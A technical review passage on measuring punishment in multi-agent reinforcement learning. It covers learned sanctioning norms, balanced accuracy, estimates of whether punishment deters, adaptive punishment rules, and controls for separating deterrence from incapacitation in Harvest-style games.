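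In Allelopathic Harvest, the learning rule that Vinitsky and colleagues propose strengthened $T_1$ early in training and had an even larger effect on $T_2$. In the Cleanup variant, the signal against free-riding was noisier and became visible only later. These signals are consistent with the view that punishment pushed agents towards a common colour. However, they measure what happened to agents of each colour, and the earlier food example shows that these outcomes could differ even if punishers ignored colour.

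The log ratio also has a drawback, because it hides the size of the difference between the probabilities. $T_1$ is 1.39 whether the probabilities of being hit are 20% for free-riders and 5% for contributors, or 0.4% and 0.1%. If a hit takes away 10 points, free-riding loses an agent an extra 1.5 points per opportunity in the first case and 0.03 in the second. The smaller loss might be too slight, compared with the ordinary variation in reward, to affect what the agent learns. Reporting the difference in probabilities beside the ratio makes the size of the loss visible, and also shows whether a rising signal comes from more hits on free-riders or fewer on contributors.

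### How an agent learns what the group punishes

Vinitsky and colleagues call their agent the Classifier Norm Model. Its classifier is a neural network separate from the policy and trained on the public log. It takes a context *c*, the image seen just before a possible punishment, and outputs a number Ψ(*c*) between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely a punishment is. For a log with *M* entries, the basic loss is

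$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{(c,z)}\big[-z\log\Psi(c)-(1-z)\log(1-\Psi(c))\big]$$

An entry adds a large amount when the classifier was confident and wrong. If an agent was hit, the entry adds 0.11 for a prediction of 0.9 and 2.30 for a prediction of 0.1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of these amounts.

Because punishments are rare compared with opportunities, a classifier can end up never predicting one. In the log of 5,000 opportunities, a classifier that recognised free-riders perfectly would minimise the basic loss by outputting 0.20 for free-riders and 0.05 for contributors. Both values are below one half, so its yes-or-no prediction would always be "no punishment". In practice, Vinitsky and colleagues draw 32 punished and 1,024 unpunished events at random from each batch, average the loss over each kind separately, and add the two averages. This gives punished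 and unpunished events equal total weight, however rare the punishments are.

This changes what the output means. With equal weights, the best possible classifier outputs

$$\Psi^*(c)=\frac{P(c\mid \text{hit})}{P(c\mid \text{hit})+P(c\mid \text{no hit})}$$

Free-riders make up half of the hits but only 800 of the 4,600 unpunished cases, or 17%, so the output for them is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.17), about 0.74. For contributors it is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.83), about 0.38. The output exceeds one half exactly when a context draws punishment more often than average, here more than 8% of the time. The classifier therefore measures disapproval relative to the group's average punishment rate, so it marks free-riding as punishable even though four in five free-riders go unpunished.

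The agent's policy receives this yes-or-no prediction as an input, along with what the agent sees. The prediction also determines the pseudoreward for a hit. The agent gains α if Ψ(*c*) is at least 0.5 and loses β otherwise.

An agent that sanctions free-riders every time earns α every time, even if the rest of the group sanctions them in only one case in five. If the others respond in the same way, the group's rate rises from 20% towards 100%, so a weak tendency early in training can grow into a firm pattern.

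In the main experiments β was twice α, so, leaving aside food and time, an agent that punished without regard to the prediction would gain reward only if the classifier marked more than two thirds of its targets. Agents can still gain from fighting over food despite the penalty. In Allelopathic Harvest, a hit against the prediction yields a net gain if it secures one extra berry. In the Cleanup variant, where the penalty is larger, it has to secure more than two apples.

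The pseudoreward applies only to punishing. An agent receives nothing extra for planting, cleaning or avoiding grey, and loses nothing for leaving a free-rider unpunished. The teaching signals matter because an agent can learn to comply only from the hits it takes itself.

### Why balanced accuracy is the right score

The rarity of punishment also makes accuracy a misleading score for a classifier. In the log of 5,000 opportunities, a program that always predicts "no punishment" is right 4,600 times (92%), although its predictions give no information about who gets punished. A classifier that predicts punishment for every free-rider and for no contributor scores lower, with 4,000 correct predictions (80%).

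Balanced accuracy averages the share of punished cases that a classifier predicts correctly with the share of unpunished cases that it predicts correctly. The program that always answers no gets 0% and 100%, so it scores 50%, no better than guessing. The classifier based on free-riding correctly predicts 200 of the 400 punished cases and 3,800 of the 4,600 unpunished cases, so it scores about 66%.

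Balanced accuracy rose above 90% in a trial run that Vinitsky and colleagues used to decide when to freeze the classifier, so the punishments in their games were far more regular than those in the example. Because one image was enough to reach this accuracy, they infer that the first punishment patterns were simple, such as hitting an agent that might compete for a visible berry or agents of a particular colour. A high score shows only that punishment is predictable, since a group that reliably punished its contributors would score just as well.

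Accuracy measured while the pseudoreward is on is partly self-fulfilling, since agents earn points by doing what the classifier predicts. Vinitsky and colleagues also trained a classifier that had no influence on the agents. Its accuracy is a fairer measure of how regular punishment was to begin with. Once they turned the pseudoreward on, accuracy settled quickly as the agents began to punish as the classifier predicted.

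### Results in Allelopathic Harvest and the Cleanup variant

Vinitsky and colleagues compared groups of these agents with groups that used the same learning algorithm without the classifier. They ran each version 20 times in Allelopathic Harvest and 10 times in a variant of Cleanup, with a different random seed for each run. The variant has two kinds of pollution, and apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on removing one of them. As in Allelopathic Harvest, the group has to settle on a common goal and then get enough agents to do the work.

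With the classifier, the most common berry colour came to cover more than half of the sites on average, compared with a third under an even split. In the Cleanup variant, agents concentrated more clearly on one kind of pollution. Most of the change in planting happened in the first 100 million training steps. After that, most runs stayed near the colour they had reached, but one fell back into complete free-riding.

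The total number of hits stayed about level in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in the Cleanup variant, so the higher returns in the two games did not come from fewer hits. But who gets hit can change a lot even when the total stays level. In the earlier log of 400 hits in 5,000 opportunities, free-riders were hit at 20% of opportunities and contributors at 5%, a ratio of 4. If the totals are the same later in training, but only 500 of the opportunities are against free-riders and 250 of the hits land on them, the free-riders' rate rises to 50% and the contributors' rate falls to about 3.3%. The ratio is then 15. The stronger teaching signals in Allelopathic Harvest suggest a shift of this kind, though the numbers here are only an illustration.

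Three variations in the Cleanup game, with 10 runs each, tested parts of the design. One left the classifier unfrozen. Another trained each agent's classifier only on punishments that the agent had experienced itself. Agents in this second variation still earned a higher return than agents without a classifier, but a lower return than agents with the public log. Vinitsky and colleagues attribute the gap to the amount of data, because an agent that learns only from its own encounters has far fewer examples for each update and learns less accurately what the group punishes. A public log randomly thinned to the same number of entries would test this. If agents did as well with the thinned log as with only their own experience, the number of examples would explain the gap. If they did worse, learning from different examples would have to matter less than supposed.

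When an agent was hit in the private condition, its classifier received the punisher's view of the scene, which the target of a real punishment rarely has. The results therefore probably overstate how much agents can learn from private experience.

The remaining variation set both α and β to 0.9, slightly less than the value of an apple, so an agent could gain by hitting against the classifier if this won it one more apple. Return fell slightly but stayed above that of the groups without a classifier, so the method does not seem to depend on the two-to-one ratio. But the researchers had chosen the main settings after trying three pairs of values in Allelopathic Harvest and two in the Cleanup variant. They also plot the variations as averages without the spread between runs, which makes small differences hard to judge.

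### Why the agents settled on a useful norm

The classifier has no information about what is good for the group. It amplifies whatever pattern of punishment already exists, and that pattern could as easily have been harmful. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain how their agents select a norm, and that in some games the same design might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

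One possible explanation is competition for berries. Untrained agents have a selfish reason to hit others near ripe berries, and the agents there have often just eaten and turned grey, so grey agents would take more than the average share of hits before any norm exists. The classifier would then mark them as punishable, and the pseudoreward would make hitting them worthwhile away from food too, so being grey would become a disadvantage in itself. This agrees with the simple early patterns that Vinitsky and colleagues suspect, but their experiments do not test it.

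If this is right, the useful norm depended on free-riders being near food more often than contributors and being recognisable in a single image. Without the colours, a classifier that sees one image could not distinguish an agent that has planted many times from one that has never planted. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that needing a visible cue limits their design, and they suggest training the classifier on short video clips.

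The comparison with ordinary agents also mixes two differences, because agents with the classifier both earn points for punishing and agree on whom to punish. Researchers could separate these by giving other groups the same pseudoreward with scrambled labels, so that agents earn it just as often but for punishing arbitrary targets. If returns rose in those groups too, the content of the norm would explain little of the gain.

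A harsher test would start from the opposite pattern. Suppose planting keeps an agent in one place, making it an easy target, and early in training agents hit planters at 10% of opportunities and free-riders at 5%. Because planters are hit more often than average, the classifier would mark planting as the offence and reward agents for punishing it. The log would then contain predictable and increasingly common antisocial punishment, with a balanced accuracy as high as that of a useful norm but the sign of $T_1$ reversed.

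## Telling effective punishments from wasted ones

A group that punishes only free-riders may still gain nothing from it. Whether a punishment was worthwhile depends on what the target and the onlookers do afterwards, which the log of sanctioning opportunities doesn't record.

### Four ways to waste a punishment

In a grid world, a punishment usually misses because its beam reaches nobody, but punishments can also miss in games without any space. In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (2021), Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien pair their agents at random at every step. Each agent cooperates or defects, and may also name one of these two actions to penalise. If its partner has just played the named action, the fine passes from the partner to the punisher. Otherwise nothing happens. Schmid et al. call a penalty that lands "successful", whatever the partner does next.

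In the game with 64 agents, the count of successful penalties is a poor guide to whether punishment works. Late in training, about 50 agents cooperated and penalised defection, about 10 cooperated and penalised cooperation, and 4 defected and penalised cooperation. With random pairing, the 50 would together meet a defector about 3 times per step, while the other 14 would meet a cooperator about 13 times. Roughly four in five successful penalties therefore hit cooperators. Nearly all the penalties for defection missed, yet an agent that switched to defecting would have been paired with an agent that penalised defection about four times in five. Agents lose no points for a miss in this game, so the missed penalties wasted nothing. If each penalty were a beam that took a point from the agent firing it, the misses would have lost those agents many points.

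A punishment can also hit an agent that did nothing wrong. Köster and colleagues call these hits "costly false-positive incidents". They happen because agents have to learn to see, aim and recognise a mark. Such a hit is at best wasted, since there is no offence to stop, and at worst effective, teaching a contributor to stop contributing.

A target may not respond to punishment, whether it follows a fixed program or is able to adapt. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), for instance, language-model agents of every size tested contributed slightly less in the final round when punishment was available than when it was not.

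Finally, the target may have been about to stop anyway. An agent that is hit while picking the last apple in a patch wouldn't have picked another one there even without the punishment. This kind of waste is the hardest to recognise because the log shows the same sequence as for an effective punishment: an offence, a hit and no further offence.

### Who changes, and when

A trained network's weights usually stay fixed within an episode. In that case, the target can behave differently after a hit only if its input or memory has changed. For example, its input can change if it has been frozen in a different place, and its memory can change if its network carries information from one step to the next. Vinitsky and colleagues give their agents this kind of memory.

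A hit can also work through learning, by making the actions before it less likely in later episodes, so it may contribute to deterrence even if it changes nothing for the rest of the current episode. Each weight update usually draws on many episodes and hits, so researchers can rarely trace a change in the weights to a single punishment. They can estimate the effect of a certain rate of punishment by training two saved copies of the agents further, one with fines switched on and one with fines switched off. To measure the effect within an episode, they can freeze the weights and look at what agents do after a hit.

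An onlooker that sees a hit may change its behaviour during the episode, but unlike the punished agent it loses no reward, so an ordinary learning algorithm has no loss to learn from. The onlooker needs another source of information, such as the public log in Vinitsky and colleagues' games, and even from that log onlookers mainly learn whom to punish. A study that credits punishment with effects on onlookers should therefore explain how they could have learned from it.

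### Comparing punished with unpunished offences

The basic estimate compares what agents do after a punished offence with what they do after a similar offence that nobody punished:

$$E=P(\text{defects again}\mid\text{punished})-P(\text{defects again}\mid\text{unpunished})$$

A negative value means that punishment reduced defection. Suppose a log contains 1,000 offences, of which agents punished 400. The offender defected again within 50 steps after 120 of the punished offences (30%) and 300 of the 600 unpunished ones (50%), so *E* is −20 percentage points.

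If no punishment provokes an agent into defecting, this also gives the number of wasted punishments. Out of every 100 punishments, 30 are followed by another offence, 50 target an agent that would have stopped anyway, and 20 change the target's behaviour. Counting every target that stopped as a success would give a success rate of 70%.

The difference affects the group's total payoff. In the four-player public goods game from the start of this report, each punishment takes a combined 4 points from the punisher and the punished, and each defection loses the group 10. A hundred punishments therefore lose the group 400 points, while preventing 20 defections saves only 200. The group would break even if each reformed defector contributed for two rounds instead of one.

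The unpunished offences have to be like the punished ones. Punishers may aim mostly at habitual offenders, who are more likely to defect again in any case. In the following example, punishment lowers defection by 20 points among both habitual and occasional offenders, but the totals suggest that it raises defection:

| Offender | Defects again after punishment | Defects again without punishment | Difference |
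|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual | 180 of 300 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | −20 points |
| Occasional | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | −20 points |
| All | 190 of 400 (47.5%) | 170 of 400 (42.5%) | +5 points |

If the punishment freezes the target, the observation period should begin when the target can act again, and after an equal delay for unpunished offenders. Otherwise the estimate includes the effect of incapacitation.

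Defection rates can also miss changes in other behaviour. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, use a broader measure, the total variation distance. They study pricing programs that keep prices high by punishing one another's price cuts, and they want to prevent this because the buyers pay for it. For each program they compare the probabilities μ of its actions after a rival defects with the probabilities ν after the rival cooperates:

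$$\lVert\mu-\nu\rVert_{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_a|\mu(a)-\nu(a)|$$

They use the distance to detect punishers, but it would work equally well for targets. Suppose that an agent spends 50% of its steps harvesting, 45% cleaning and 5% firing its beam after an unpunished offence, and 30%, 50% and 20% after a punished one. The distance is ½(20 + 5 + 15) = 20 points. Of the 20 points that harvesting lost, 15 went into firing at others, so the fall in harvesting alone would make the punishment look more successful than it was. The distance alone would not show this either, because it measures only the size of the change, so a study should also report which actions became more or less frequent.

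Both measures depend on recognising offences correctly. Sivachandran and Paleja prove that if up to a share α of the labels on each side is wrong, the distance can shrink by as much as 2α. In the simplest case, if 10% of the actions labelled as offences were harmless and 10% of those labelled as harmless were offences, a true difference of 30 points would appear as 24.

### Forcing an offence

Matching always leaves some doubt about whether the offences were alike. With simulated agents, researchers can make an agent commit the same offence twice and allow the punishment only once. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, did this with pairs of trading agents. Each agent has to sell 100 units of the same asset in ten steps, and every sale lowers the price for both. All ten pairs, trained separately, learned to hold back their early sales, which gave both agents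 lower costs than the Nash equilibrium would.

Koulouris and Campajola first trained a new agent against the average of these selling schedules to find a profitable departure from it. They then froze the ten pairs and forced one agent in each to make the first trade of that departure. In one version, the other agent responded as it had learned to, by selling more in steps 2 to 5, which pushed the price down while the offender still had units to sell. In the other version, it kept to its usual schedule.

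The test needs three costs for the offender: $C_B$ if it never departs from the schedule, $C_0$ if it departs and the other agent does not react, and $C_R$ if the other agent does react. From these come the gain from the offence and the loss from the punishment:

$$G=C_B-C_0,\qquad H=C_R-C_0$$

Punishment deters the offence, on average, if *H* is at least as large as *G*. If the costs were 10.0, 9.6 and 10.3, for example, the offence would gain 0.4 (*G*) and the punishment would take away 0.7 (*H*). In Koulouris and Campajola's experiment, *H* exceeded *G* in all 10,000 paired cases, but that number overstates the evidence. Prices had almost no random variation and the frozen agents always chose the same action in the same situation, so the 500 repetitions for each pair and role were nearly identical. There were at most 20 distinct comparisons.

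The criterion measures whether an offence leaves the offender with a net gain, not whether the offender stops. An agent with a fixed program could lose more than it gained every time and still keep offending. Agents that learn from reward, though, would be expected to stop committing offences that no longer benefit them. The forced test also helps because the agents rarely departed from the schedule by themselves by the end of training, so an ordinary log would have contained few punishments to evaluate.

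### The criterion in Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation

An agent in the middle of a game can't replay an offence to see what would have happened without punishment. Tang and colleagues therefore let each agent judge its punishments by the target's record. Their method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, begins with the network that also sets the intensity of each punishment. When agent *i* watches agent *j*, this detector of defection assigns a probability σ to each of *j*'s possible actions, and its training maximises

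$$J=\mathbb{E}_{a^j\sim\sigma}\left[-r^i\right]+\beta H(\sigma)$$

Here $r^i$ is the watching agent's reward, and *H*(σ) is the entropy of the distribution, which is larger when the probabilities are more even (this *H* is unrelated to the loss *H* above). The entropy term, weighted by β, keeps the network from putting all the probability on the single most harmful action. The threshold for defection is the average probability, $1/|\mathcal{A}^j|$. The detector finishes training before the policy starts to learn.

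In each situation, the distribution that maximises this expression is proportional to $e^{-r^i(a)/\beta}$. If three of four actions leave *i*'s reward unchanged and the fourth reduces it by 2 points, then with β = 1 the fourth has a probability of 0.71 and the others 0.10 each. The threshold is 0.25, so only the harmful action counts as defection.

The threshold is relative, however. If three actions would give *i* 5 points and the fourth 4 points, the fourth gets a probability of 0.48 and counts as defection, even though *i* benefits from all four. The objective also includes only the same step's reward, so it seems better suited to immediate harm than to the slow depletion of a resource, as in Harvest.

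Agent *i* then divides time into windows of *L* steps and records $f_s$, the frequency with which *j* defected in window *s*. It treats its punishment in that window as ineffective if

$$\left(f_s\ge f_{s-1}\;\lor\;|f_s-\bar f_s|<\varepsilon\right)\land f_s\ge\varepsilon$$

where $\bar f_s$ is the average frequency in all earlier windows and ε is a small tolerance. In words, defection either did not fall since the previous window or stayed close to its earlier average, and it is still above a negligible level. The last condition protects punishment that has almost eliminated defection, since the frequency then has no room to fall. In window *m*, the probability that *i* punishes a defection by *j* is one minus the share of past windows that were ineffective:

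$$p=1-\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{s=1}^{m-1}\mathbf{1}[\text{window }s\text{ was ineffective}]$$

Suppose *j* defected with frequencies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.04 in windows 0 to 4, and the tolerance is 0.05.

| Window | Frequency | Average of earlier windows | Ineffective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | – | No, by default |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | No by default, but yes by the formula |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Yes |
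| 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 | No |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.80 | No |

Tang and colleagues write that punishment in windows 0 and 1 counts as effective by default. Under that rule, only window 2 is ineffective, and the probability for window 5 is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. But the sum in their equation starts at window 1 and makes no exception for that window. Taken literally, the equation gives two ineffective windows and a probability of 0.5. Anyone who reimplements the method has to choose between the two readings.

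The choice matters most for a target that always defects. With the default, every window from 2 onwards is ineffective, and the probability in window *m* is 1/(*m* − 1), which is 0.5 in window 3, 0.25 in window 5 and 0.1 in window 11. The probability approaches zero but never reaches it. Over the first 100 windows, the agent punishes about as much as it would in 7 windows at full probability. Under the literal reading, it punishes in windows 0 and 1 and then stops permanently.

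### Results in four games

Tang and colleagues tested the method in the Coin Game and three other games, with five training runs each. In the Snowdrift game, an agent that clears a pile of snow loses 4 points, and everyone, including that agent, receives 6. In the Stag Hunt, two or more agents can catch a stag and share 10 points, or each can catch a hare alone for 1 point. In the Foraging game, some of the 12 agents can eat forbidden berries worth 4 points, but doing so permanently reduces the value of the common berries from 3 points to 1.

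Agents with the adaptive method learned to leave each other's coins alone, clear the snow, hunt stags and avoid the forbidden berries. The Foraging result is some evidence that the detector can handle lasting harm. Agents still defected in at least some games under most of the competing methods, which included a punishment action without this machinery. However, the researchers set each fine to offset the gain from defecting, so the agents did not have to learn how severe a punishment needs to be.

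They then removed parts of the method, and the collective return changed as follows:

| Version | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.628 | 119.618 | 18.960 | 439.283 |
| Untrained detector | 0.010 | 31.804 | 0.014 | 60.645 |
| Punishment probability fixed at 1 | 24.617 | 119.458 | 18.959 | 438.760 |

With an untrained detector, agents punish more or less arbitrary actions and lose most of their return. Fixing the probability at 1 lowers the return by less than 0.2% in every game. The cooperation in these experiments therefore came from punishing the right actions, and the test for ineffective punishment contributed almost nothing. Tang and colleagues explain that when all agents use the method, they soon learn to avoid punishment, so there are few defections left to punish at any probability.

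The measure would also have hidden much of the benefit, because the table reports the reward from the environment without fees and fines. An agent that saved fees by no longer punishing a target that doesn't respond would not score higher for doing so. The return including fees and fines would be the natural test of a method meant to avoid unnecessary fees.

The adaptive probability does matter against opponents that don't respond to punishment. In the public goods game and the Stag Hunt, Tang and colleagues paired their agents with learning agents and with programs that always defected, always cooperated or acted at random. The adaptive agents punished defectors often at first and less often as the punishment failed. Agents with the probability fixed at 1 kept punishing the unresponsive programs at a high rate.

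Methods that reward agents for punishing did badly in the same experiments. In the Coin Game, such agents came to punish every action. Tang and colleagues also tested Schmid and colleagues' method, in which the punisher receives the fine. In the Snowdrift, Stag Hunt and Foraging games, its agents neglected the task and earned less than ordinary learners that had a punishment action. Schmid and colleagues had reported over 90% cooperation with the same idea among up to 128 agents, but those agents only had to choose between cooperating and defecting. In the later games, agents also had to learn to move around and find food or snow. Rewarding punishment distracts agents more when the task itself is hard to learn. Both this comparison and the Coin Game result come from the developers of a rival method.

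### Where the adaptive criterion goes wrong

The test for ineffective punishment includes no comparison with unpunished cases, and it does not depend on whether *i* punished *j* during the window. If *j* stops defecting because the apples ran out, or because a third agent punished it, the window counts as a success for *i*.

The opposite error, counting effective punishment as wasted, may do more damage. Suppose an agent would defect 90% of the time without punishment, and punishment holds it at 30%. The successive defection frequencies are 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. A comparison with unpunished offences would show a reduction of 60 percentage points. Under Tang and colleagues' rule, however, windows 2, 3 and 4 are ineffective because the frequency has stopped falling, and the probability of punishment drops to 0.25. If defection then rises, the windows in which it rises also count as ineffective,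 and the probability drops further. The exception for negligible defection doesn't apply, because 30% is far above the tolerance.

Chance also produces false successes. Take windows of 25 steps, a tolerance of 0.05, and an agent that defects at random half the time and ignores punishment. In about 31% of windows, its defection frequency will both fall below the previous window's and differ from its average by more than the tolerance. The probability of punishment therefore settles near 0.31 instead of zero. With windows of 2,500 steps, the frequency would hardly ever stray 0.05 from its average, and the punisher would almost stop punishing. However, it would also take longer to notice a real change.

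A patient defector might even benefit from the rule. In Tang and colleagues' five-player public goods game, an agent gains 0.4 points by keeping its point, and each of the four others can fine it 0.7. Keeping the point is therefore unprofitable only while 4 × 0.7 × *p* > 0.4, or *p* > 1/7. For an agent that has defected from the start, *p* falls to 1/7 in window 8, and defection is profitable from window 9. Tang and colleagues' proof that their agents converge to cooperation does not cover this case, because it assumes that every defector receives the full fine from everyone. The problem did not appear in their experiments because the learning opponents shifted towards cooperation, but Tang and colleagues did not train an opponent to exploit the rule.

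$f_s$ tracks only the punished agent, so it leaves out any effect on onlookers. If each punishment lowers the target's chance of defecting by 20 percentage points and that of each of ten onlookers by 3, it prevents, on average, 0.2 defections by the target and 0.3 by the onlookers. Punishing a target that never responds would still prevent 0.3 defections, but Tang and colleagues' agents would learn to stop doing it. To estimate the effect on onlookers, researchers can compare agents that have just seen a punished offence with agents that have just seen a similar unpunished one.

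### Other meanings of ineffective punishment

Nguyen and colleagues use "ineffective" for a ratio of fine to fee below 1, whatever the punishment does to behaviour.

Perc and Szolnoki (2012), in *Self-organization of punishment in structured populations*, do judge punishment by its results, but their players respond to failure by punishing more, the opposite of what Tang and colleagues' agents do. The players are arranged in a network and sometimes adopt a neighbour's strategy. As *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) describes the model, cooperators start out without punishing. Each time a defector's strategy replaces a cooperator's, the remaining cooperators in the groups concerned raise their punishment by one step, which increases both the fine and the fee. The presence of defectors alone does not trigger an increase. Perc and Szolnoki found that this could deter defectors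 at a negligible overall cost.

The two rules, raising the fine and giving up, suit different causes of failure. If the fine is too small, a larger one may deter the defector, and giving up forgoes that chance. If the target cannot respond to fines, a larger one only adds to the waste. Defection frequencies look the same in both cases, so an agent would have to vary the fine to find out which one it faces.

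The effect of a fine can also depend on where the target is. In the spatial model in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (2025), punishment changed behaviour most along the borders between cooperators and defectors. Punishers that concentrated the same total budget there protected growing clusters of cooperators, while isolated punishers surrounded by defectors soon disappeared. *E* averaged over the whole map could therefore be close to zero even though punishment works well at the borders.

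## Separating deterrence from removal and competition

In Harvest, punishment can raise the group's return even if no agent learns anything from it. A time-out beam keeps its target away from the apples while they grow back. This is incapacitation, which reduces defection because the offender cannot act, whereas deterrence reduces it because agents have learned to expect punishment. Agents may also fire for their own benefit, to get to an apple before a rival or to keep others out of an area, and the group may gain or lose as a side effect.

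A simple fishery model shows how similar incapacitation and deterrence can look. Let *S* be the stock of apples, *K* its size when nobody picks any, and *r* its growth rate. The stock grows by $rS(1-S/K)$ per step, and each of *n* active agents picks a share *q* of it. The stock is stable when growth equals the total harvest *H*, which gives

$$S=K\left(1-\frac{nq}{r}\right),\qquad H=nqS=nqK\left(1-\frac{nq}{r}\right)$$

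Suppose *r* = 16*q*. With 12 active agents, the stock settles at 25% of its full size and the group harvests 3*qK* per step. With 9 active agents, each picking the same share of the available apples as before, the stock settles at 44% and the harvest rises by 31% to 3.94*qK*. The stock and harvest would be the same if all 12 agents stayed in play and each picked a 25% smaller share of the available apples. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish removal from deterrence using the collective harvest or the state of the resource. The two cases differ in the share that each active agent picks, so researchers should compare agents' harvesting at equal apple densities, counting only the steps in which they are in play.

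### The three phases of the commons experiment

Perolat and colleagues call the three phases of their Harvest experiment naïvety (plenty), tragedy (depletion) and maturity (recovery). During naïvety, peace rose as agents stopped firing, but sustainability was already falling as they learned to head for dense patches. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. At the worst point of the tragedy phase, the agents had stripped the map about 500 steps into the episode, and nothing more could grow.

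The maturity phase began when agents learned that hitting a rival when apples were very scarce left them the apples the rival would have taken. They gradually began to do this when apples were more plentiful too. Peace declined steadily, while efficiency and sustainability recovered and the apples lasted the whole episode.

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to a smaller "effective population size". Twelve agents have 12,000 agent-steps in a 1,000-step episode, and each hit removes 25. Reducing the average number of active agents to 9, as in the fishery example, would take 120 hits per episode.

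Agents trained without the beam often used up the apples before the episode ended, but both incapacitation and deterrence would explain why they differed from agents trained with it. The continuing rise in hits fits incapacitation better, because if hits had taught agents to spare the last apples, there would have been fewer offences to punish as the resource recovered. But a time-out makes an agent miss apples, so some agents may also have learned from it.

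Other Harvest experiments produced a similar gain by accident. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found training runs in which one of the five agents failed to learn and collected no apples. The collective return in these runs was very high because, with one fewer harvester, the others could more easily harvest sustainably. They called this solution spurious and excluded the runs from their results. An agent that never learns to collect apples has much the same effect on the apple supply as one in permanent time-out, but the other agents learn nothing about punishment from its inactivity.

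### Guarding a territory

Perolat and colleagues also ran a version in which only one of the twelve agents could fire. That agent learned to hold a territory. It stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others, kept them out with its beam, and collected more apples. Apples stayed plentiful inside the territory, while the other eleven agents generally depleted the rest of the map.

The tagging agent had a selfish reason to harvest carefully, since it would probably get any apples it left to regrow. In a separate experiment, an agent alone on a small map also learned to harvest sustainably. The eleven other agents kept stripping the apples wherever they could reach them, so they learned little about harvesting from the time-outs. They may well have learned to stay out of the territory, though, in which case the time-outs deterred trespassing. Researchers should therefore specify which behaviour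 they expect punishment to deter.

Walls made territories easier to hold. On maps where all twelve agents could fire and each walled region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to exclude others could take most of the apples for a long time. Its lead eventually disappeared when the regions were equally productive, but persisted when one region had denser, faster-growing apples. With more entrances or no walls, learning first brought no lasting advantage of this kind. Walls do not change the harm done by picking a last apple or the length of a time-out, so if moving them changes who benefits from the beam, agents are probably using it at least partly for exclusion.

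The estimated payoffs also changed during training. After 500 episodes, replacing an agent that tags with one that doesn't lowered the returns of all the others, as one would expect if every tagger reduces the number of agents harvesting. After 3,000 episodes, once more than five agents did not tag, another such replacement helped the remaining taggers and hurt the non-taggers. A tagger then benefited from having fewer rivals that tag, which looks more like competition.

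### Firing to compete for food

Agents also use their beams where no resource needs protecting. In Gathering, the two-player game of Leibo and colleagues, each apple returns after a fixed number of steps, regardless of how many are left, so there is no overharvesting to punish. Two hits remove the rival for a set time, during which the shooter has the apples to itself.

In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples returned and how long a removed agent stayed away. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when removal lasted longer. A longer time-out makes each successful attack more valuable, but if the beam worked mainly as a deterrent, a longer time-out should eventually lead to fewer offences and fewer hits. Varying its length is therefore a useful test of why agents fire, although hits might also rise early in training under deterrence, before agents have learned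 what to avoid.

The agents' settings also affected how often they fired. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards fired more, since the benefit of removing a rival comes later. Agents with larger neural networks also fired more, probably because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. Training on a larger store of past experience reduced firing, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to agents learning to dodge. Dodging complicates any study of deterrence, because an agent that keeps away from a punisher takes fewer hits without having accepted any rule.

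Later work describes both uses of the beam explicitly. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes how agents in Gathering can attack others to monopolise apples, which lowers total welfare. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) uses HarvestPatch with a 50-step time-out and notes that tagging can "reduce the effective group size" and so make the dilemma less severe.

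Removing a player helps the group less in Cleanup than in Harvest. Removing a free-rider leaves more apples for the others but doesn't clean the river, and removing a cleaner leaves the river dirtier. A higher collective return is therefore harder to explain by removal alone in Cleanup than in Harvest.

### Six controls

Researchers can separate the explanations by changing one part of the punishment at a time. In the table, gain means the increase in apples eaten, not in return, over a group with no beam. Competition has no column because it is a motive for firing, and hits made for that motive can incapacitate, deter or do both.

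| Control | If the gain comes from removal | If the gain comes from deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Train with the beam disabled | No gain | No gain |
| Keep the fine, drop the removal | No gain | Gain remains |
| Keep the removal, drop the fine | Gain remains | Gain shrinks |
| Hit agents at random at the same rate | Most of the gain remains | Gain disappears |
| Freeze the targets' policies before they meet the beam | Gain appears at once | No gain |
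| Replay an episode with one hit deleted | The target harvests more, but only in the steps it would have missed | The target may also harvest less carefully afterwards, if it has a memory |

As a control, Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* made the same comparison using fines, which remove no agents.

In Harvest, Hughes and colleagues used a beam that fined agents without removing them from the game. One inequity-averse agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, which is the best evidence in these experiments that a beam can do more than incapacitate. Effective policing did not develop when the researchers delayed the internal penalty that prompts such an agent to fire, so that the penalty no longer coincided with the overharvesting.

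However, all the agents in the comparison had the beam, including the ordinary ones. Hughes and colleagues changed one agent's reward, which could also affect how it harvests. They also suggest that in Harvest, avoiding the policing agent may be a form of cooperation, since it leaves the apples near that agent unpicked. If agents are fined but not removed, incapacitation can't explain the result, but the guarding of a territory still could, so a study of this kind should also record where agents go after a fine.

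Removal without fines, the standard design in Perolat and colleagues' work, does not isolate incapacitation, because an agent that misses 25 steps of harvesting can learn to avoid that loss. One remedy would be to credit the absent agent with the apples it would normally have picked. The agent would still be absent but would have much less reason to avoid another time-out.

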